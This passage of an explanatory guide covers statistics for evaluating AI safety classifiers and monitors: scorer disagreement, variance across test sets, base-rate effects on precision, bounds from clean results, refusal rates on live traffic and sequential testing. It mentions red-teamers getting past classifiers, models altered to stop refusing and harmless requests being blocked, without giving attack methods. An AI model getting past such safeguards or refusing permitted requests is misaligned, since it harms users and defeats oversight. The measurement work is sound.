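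The scorers applied very different standards. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions test, that test's own scorer labelled 97% of the answers unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer labelled about 12% unsafe. Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate by 15.5 points (the median standard deviation), and changing the prompt set moved it by 9.9. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because the scorer mattered more than the prompt set for only eight of the 13 models.

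The rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it hardly distinguished between models. Across the remaining combinations, Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose makers had altered them to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. In the middle of the ranking, a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

Agreement between tests also depended on the kind of harm. The average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. A claim that one model handles privacy better than another may therefore hold on only one test.

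### Rankings across test sets

The ranking of safety classifiers also changes with the test set. The table gives the F1 ranks of five of the ten classifiers in *HaloGuard 1.0* on four of its seven test sets.

| Classifier | OpenAI's 2022 set | Aegis | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 4B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 (tied) |
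| ShieldGemma 27B | 4 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Qwen3Guard trails ShieldGemma by 11.7 points on OpenAI's set and leads it by 22.4 on Aegis. Sampling error can't produce a reversal of that size. Both differences are probably real, and they reflect the policies and kinds of prompts in each set.

### Putting this variation into the interval

An interval can include these sources of variation if the evaluator treats test sets, templates and labellers as samples from larger groups, just as earlier calculations treated test cases. Suppose an evaluator measures the gap between two classifiers on S test sets, with T templates, L labellers and n cases in total. If every template and labeller covers every set, and the effects simply add up, then:

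variance of the average gap = V(sets)/S + V(templates)/T + V(labellers)/L + V(cases)/n

Each V is the variance of the gap across the members of a group. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 3 points across test sets, 1 across templates and 1 across labellers. Suppose also that the classifiers disagree on 11% of cases, which gives a standard deviation of 33 points across cases. With seven sets, three templates, three labellers and 5,000 cases, the standard error is 1.47 points. Using 50,000 cases would reduce it only to 1.41, while spreading the original 5,000 over 14 sets would reduce it to 1.24.

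The published scores are enough to estimate the error that comes from the choice of test sets. The smaller HaloGuard leads PolyGuard-Qwen by an average of 3.9 points over seven sets, with differences ranging from −3.6 points on Aegis to 12.0 on ToxicChat. These differences have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so the average has a standard error of 5.8/√7, or 2.2 points. With only seven values, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.96 and runs from −1.5 to 9.3 points. Sampling error in the test cases alone would give a margin of only about one point. The data therefore show that HaloGuard is ahead on average on these seven sets, but not that it would be ahead on average on other sets of the same sort.

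The same approach works for templates. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.7 points across the seven templates. Young's published interval for this classifier accounts only for the choice of prompts and extends about 2.5 points either side of its score. If it also accounted for an unknown template, it would extend at least 13 points either side.

To measure how much the gap between the classifiers depends on the labeller, the evaluator needs several people to label the same cases independently, and then scores both classifiers against each person's labels. Keeping only the majority vote loses this information. A bootstrap can handle all the factors at once by drawing test sets, templates and labellers with replacement, and then drawing cases within each chosen set.

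With only two or three templates or labellers, the estimate of the variance between them is very uncertain. Public test sets are not a random sample of any population, so an interval calculated as if they were is only a rough guide. And no interval accounts for an error shared by every labeller or every test set, such as using a policy that differs from the buyer's.

A company can leave variation that doesn't matter to it out of its interval, as with XSTest's types of prompt. If it has already settled on a template and written its policy, it can run both classifiers with that template on cases labelled under that policy.

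## Rare misses and false alarms in live use

A classifier's precision on a test set is a poor estimate of its precision in a product, because unsafe messages are usually much rarer in the product. Suppose a product receives a million messages, one in 1,000 of them unsafe, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The classifier catches 900 unsafe messages and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe messages. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are right, a precision of 8.3%.

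*Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of language models that look for hidden intentions in other models' text, gives the general formula. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b:

precision = rb/(rb + f(1 − b))

People who overlook the base rate b and expect most flags to be right commit the base-rate fallacy. To guard against it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. At that base rate, a monitor that just meets both conditions has a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. If only one message in 1,000 were unsafe, a monitor with a recall of 90% would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% for 70% of its flags to be right.

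The number of correct flags per false alarm is (r/f) × b/(1 − b). The base rate changes this number by the same factor for every classifier, so a ranking by precision depends only on r/f. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this point about tools that check citations. At a 2% base rate, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 were false alarms, but the base rate doesn't change how the tools rank by precision. In the running example, r/f is 17.0 for A and 16.2 for B, so A has the higher precision at any base rate, even where B has the higher F1.

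### Telling small false-alarm rates apart

On a million safe messages, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% blocks 1,000 more of them than a rate of 0.4%. To detect this difference with 80% power on separate samples, each classifier needs:

n = 7.85 × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.004 × 0.996)/0.001²

This takes about 70,000 safe cases per classifier. If both classify the same messages and disagree on 0.3% of the safe ones, about 24,000 safe messages are enough. The test half of ToxicChat has about 4,700.

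*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its classifier flagged one of 238 safe prompts, a false-alarm rate of 0.42%. A comparison system flagged 85 of the same prompts, so the improvement is real. But the rate itself is very uncertain, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.01% to 2.3%. If one message in 1,000 were unsafe and the classifier kept its reported recall of 98%, its precision would be about 90% at the low end of that interval and 4% at the high end.

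### The rule of three

A classifier that misses nothing on a test set can still have a miss rate above zero. If its true miss rate is q, it catches all n unsafe cases with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is:

q ≈ 3/n

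With 100 cases the bound is 3%. The same rule applies to a classifier that raises no false alarms on n safe cases.

Several classifiers have perfect or nearly perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests. The benchmark has no safe prompts, so F1 depends only on the number of misses. The table shows the number of misses implied by each F1 score in *HaloGuard 1.0*, along with the one-sided 95% bound.

| Classifier | F1 | Misses out of 100 | Upper bound on the miss rate |
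|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 (both sizes), PolyGuard-Qwen | 100% | 0 | 3.0% |
| WildGuard, Qwen3Guard 4B and 8B | 99.5% | 1 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 99.0% | 2 | 6.2% |
| NemoGuard | 98.5% | 3 | 7.6% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 98.0% | 4 | 8.9% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 84.4% | 27 | 35% |

A perfect score supports the claim that a classifier catches at least 97% of prompts like these. It doesn't show that the classifier is better than one with four misses, because a split of 4 to 0 has an exact p-value of 0.125. ShieldGemma is the only one of the ten classifiers that the test can separate from the others.

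A single label can also determine whether a score is perfect. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B rose from 99.5% to 100% after label corrections, which suggests that the corrections changed the label of the one prompt the model had missed.

In *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) warn that a clean result means only that the test found no risks. They wrote the prompts to be simple and extremely unsafe, and acknowledge that real users may rarely send anything like them. The set has only 20 prompts for each of five kinds of harm, so a classifier that catches all 20 on suicide and self-harm could still miss up to 14% of such prompts.

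### What a clean result is worth

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audited eight safety suites for chat models, each with 250 to 2,100 prompts. The rare event in these suites is a harmful answer, but the same calculations apply to a classifier's misses.

Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one. None of the eight suites has that many. Their power ranges from 15% for XSTest's 250 safe prompts to 59% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. These figures apply when the two models' results are independent. If both models are given the same prompts, a paired test could lower the one-sided requirement to roughly 1,200, provided the safer model fails only where the other does. The largest suite might then be sufficient.

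Showing that one model is safe enough can take far fewer prompts than comparing two. Kaur calculates the chance of a false all-clear, in which a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful answers during a test. Keeping this chance below 5% takes 299 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. At a rate of 0.1% it takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model with that rate would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench.

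Kaur also measures the strength of the evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. The ratio for a clean result on n prompts is:

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.073 times as likely if the rate of harmful answers is 1% as it is at half that rate, so it is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. When the higher rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and a clean result is hardly evidence for either rate. The table, converted from Kaur's figures, also shows what a single harmful answer would imply.

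| Harm rates compared | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favours the lower rate by 13.7 | Favours the lower rate by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Favours the lower rate by 3.7 | Favours the lower rate by 1.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favours the lower rate by 1.3 | Favours the higher rate by 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Favours the lower rate by 1.03 | Favours the higher rate by 1.9 |

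A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would give about five in 500 test cases, so a single harmful answer can be evidence that a model's rate is lower than 1%. For rarer harms, a test with one failure is more informative than a test with none.

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the ratio must reach 1/100. That takes 915 prompts if p is 1%, 9,204 if p is 0.1% and 92,097 if p is 0.01%.

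For a safety classifier, p is the miss rate and n is the number of unsafe cases. A perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests is over 200 times as likely with a miss rate of 5% as with one of 10%, but only 2.8 times as likely with 1% as with 2%. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against frequent misses but weak evidence about rare ones. Larger samples are also harder to collect for classifiers than for chat models. If one message in 1,000 is unsafe, finding 2,995 unsafe cases in random traffic would require labelling about three million messages.

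All these figures assume independent cases. Correlated cases make a clean result more likely at any given miss rate. For grouped cases, Kaur recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the miss rate vary between groups. Suppose 300 unsafe prompts come in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups. A classifier with a 1% miss rate would then get a clean result 12% of the time, compared with 5% if the prompts were independent.

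A clean result is also no evidence of how a classifier will perform on live traffic unless the test prompts resemble that traffic. Kaur compared two of the suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a common measure of shared wording, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, so this doesn't show that the suites differ from real attacks.

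### Refusals on Anthropic's traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that guards a chat model against requests for help with chemical weapons. An earlier prototype, built for a wider range of weapons, refused about 44% of traffic. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the improved system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

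*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the paper, describes this 0.38-point rise in the refusal rate as not statistically significant. The published error bars are calculated for each refusal rate separately, as a proportion. Comparing the two rates that way would not detect a rise this small if they averaged more than about 1%.

A paired test might well have led to the opposite conclusion. If both systems handled the same 5,000 conversations, and the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, the p-value would be below 0.0001. With the same net increase, it would stay below 0.05 as long as the outcome changed in no more than 93 conversations. The increase is probably real, and at the measured rate it would add 3,800 refusals per million conversations.

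Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They also paid outside testers to try to get past each one. The table includes the serious vulnerabilities the testers found.

| System | Refusals on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, reimplemented | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
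| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system's 0.05% rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers judged live traffic without blocking it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the 0.38 points measured for the original system in 2025. But the earlier figure is a rise in refusals per conversation, while the later one is a flag rate per query, and the two come from different chat models, periods and policies. Compared with the reimplemented previous generation, the drop is 32%, and two of the other systems refused less than the final one.

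Cunningham and colleagues give no traffic sample sizes, confidence intervals or significance tests for these rates. Distinguishing 0.050% from 0.036% takes about 340,000 queries per system in separate samples. A popular chatbot probably receives more than that in a month, so differences between the periods and between the chat models are a more likely source of error than chance.

The vulnerability counts are much less certain. The final system's rate, one in 198,000 queries, is the lowest of the four, but the difference from 13 in 695,000 has an exact p-value of about 0.3. This calculation treats the queries as independent, whereas Kaur argues that when a tester adapts each attempt to the last, the whole campaign is one trial, so the effective sample sizes are far smaller.

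### Refusals and false alarms

A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it is not a false-alarm rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for AI agents, makes the same distinction for block rates and for disagreements between an active policy and one on trial. These can point to cases worth investigating, but measuring error rates requires labels from independent reviewers. When nearly all traffic is safe, a low refusal rate does imply a low false-alarm rate, but it doesn't limit the miss rate. For example, a classifier that flags 0.05% of all such traffic can't have a false-alarm rate much above 0.05%.

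Test sets can greatly overstate false alarms in live use, because many of their safe prompts are deliberately borderline. *HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes false alarms on borderline prompts from those on ordinary messages. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of borderline prompts and 0.05% of ordinary ones, and borderline prompts make up 1% of safe traffic. Its false-alarm rate would be 5% on a test set of borderline prompts but about 0.1% in live use.

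The threshold matters even more. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), one detector flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample when its threshold came from one dataset. With a threshold from another dataset, it flagged none of about 1,000. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate in the second case could still be as high as about 0.3%.

Developers also balance misses against false alarms differently for different products. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85% in the company's tests. For the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. The 85% figure is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many users the update affects. The rate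 could have fallen from 2% to 0.3% or from 0.2% to 0.03%, and confirming the smaller fall would take about ten times as many cases.

### Finding the misses

Labelling only flagged messages gives a classifier's precision but not its recall. In the million-message example, reviewers who labelled all 10,890 flagged messages would find the 900 unsafe messages the classifier caught, but none of the 100 it missed. Those are among the 989,110 unflagged messages, so a random sample of unflagged messages would contain only about one miss per 9,900.

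In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from their company, Slingshot AI. Clinicians reviewed a random 600 and found six that involved suicide risk or self-harm. A language model used as a classifier had flagged all six, along with five others. The 600 labels gave a fairly precise false-alarm rate of 0.8%, but the 95% interval for recall ran from 54% to 100% because it rested on only six cases.

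In all six cases Ash gave the user crisis resources, such as a hotline number. From this, Stamatis and colleagues derive an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the share of all conversations in which a user at risk received none. Only about 1% of conversations involved such a risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that about half of the users at risk received no crisis resources.

They also searched for misses more efficiently by having the language model judge each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025 four times. Clinicians reviewed the 276 conversations that the model had flagged at least once but Ash's own safety classifier had not, and confirmed 45 cases. In a similar review of 10,000 conversations from December, they checked only those with at least three flags and confirmed 35 more, so Ash's classifier had missed at least 80 cases in total.

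Even so, the classifier's recall remains unknown, because the clinicians didn't review the 456 conversations both systems flagged. Its recall among conversations that the language model flagged would be 85% if all 456 were real cases and 74% if half were.

Stratified sampling extends this approach to the whole of the traffic. The evaluator divides messages into bands by classifier score, labels a random sample from each band, and weights each label by the number of messages it represents. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses in the example have scores just below the threshold:

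| Band | Messages | Unsafe | Labelled | Unsafe messages expected in the sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 900 | 2,000 | 165 | 5.4 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 80 | 7,000 | 28 | 2.9 |
| Low scores | 969,110 | 20 | 23,000 | 0.5 | 42.1 |

Suppose the reviewers find 165 unsafe messages in the flagged band, 28 in the middle band and one in the low band. Multiplying by the weights gives about 898, 80 and 42, so estimated recall is 898/1,020, or 88%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 165/194, or 85%, a figure that depends on how many messages the evaluator chose to label in each band.

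The estimated number of unsafe messages in a band has a variance of N²p(1 − p)/n, where N is the size of the band, p is its share of unsafe messages and n is the number of messages labelled. When the bands are combined with the delta method, 32,000 labels give recall a standard error of 3 points. A simple random sample would need 100,000 labels for the same precision. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the middle band, because splitting the messages only into flagged and unflagged would still require about 95,000 labels.

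The estimate is still weakest in the low band, where the sample will probably contain at most one unsafe message, so the standard error is only a planning figure. If the reviewers find none, estimated recall is 92%, but under the rule of three, up to 3/23,000 of the band could still be unsafe. That would add 126 misses and lower recall to 81%. An evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by using a second classifier to search the low band for likely misses, as long as some labels still come from a random sample of the rest.

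### Repeated looks at accumulating data

If a team tests two classifiers on live traffic every week and stops as soon as the difference is significant, each test adds another chance of a false finding. If the classifiers are equally good and each week adds the same amount of data, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after 20, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

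The simplest remedy is to fix the number of cases in advance and test once. A team that wants the option to stop early can schedule several checks of the results and use a stricter significance cutoff at each. With five equally spaced checks, a cutoff of 1.6% at each keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. For 80% power, this raises the maximum number of cases by about 23%, but the test often ends sooner when the difference is large.

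A likelihood ratio can provide a test that stays valid however often the team looks. Suppose two classifiers have disagreed m times and B was right on b of those cases. One hypothesis is the fair coin of McNemar's test. The alternative is a coin with an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The ratio of the probabilities of the results under the two hypotheses is:

2ᵐ/((m + 1) × C(m, b))

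Here C(m, b) is the number of ways to choose b cases from m. The ratio starts at 1 and can't be negative. If the coin is fair, the ratio's average value after the next toss equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its average therefore stays at 1, even if the team stops when the ratio reaches 20. This means a fair coin has at most a 1/20 chance of ever producing a ratio of 20, so the team can declare a difference whenever the ratio gets that high.

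For the split of 21 to 12 between B and A, the ratio is only 0.7. With 33 disagreements, the ratio first exceeds 20 at a split of 26 to 7, while the chi-squared form of McNemar's test requires only 23 to 10. The ratio's requirement is stricter because it allows for checking the results after every case.

The same reasoning gives an interval for a single rate. The interval contains every rate that keeps the ratio below 20 when used in place of the fair coin. If a classifier has flagged 50 of 10,000 safe messages, the Wilson interval is 0.38% to 0.66%, and the always-valid interval is 0.25% to 0.87%. The always-valid interval narrows to between 0.30% and 0.77% if the team assumes, before seeing any data, that all rates up to 2% are equally likely and higher ones are impossible. It remains valid even if that assumption is wrong. For a classifier with no misses on 100 unsafe cases, the always-valid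 method raises the upper bound from 3.0% to 7.3%.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests a related guarantee on monitors that raise an alarm if a language model is going wrong while solving a mathematics problem. One monitor is meant to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit at any stopping point. It mostly did, but on one language model it exceeded limits of 5% and 10%. Monitors of this type caught more wrong solutions than simpler monitors did, but raised their alarms much later.

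Always-valid intervals also depend on the rate staying constant. If a new group of users arrives in the third month, an interval for all the data so far may describe neither the old traffic nor the new. The team can start a new interval for each period, but each will then be based on fewer cases.
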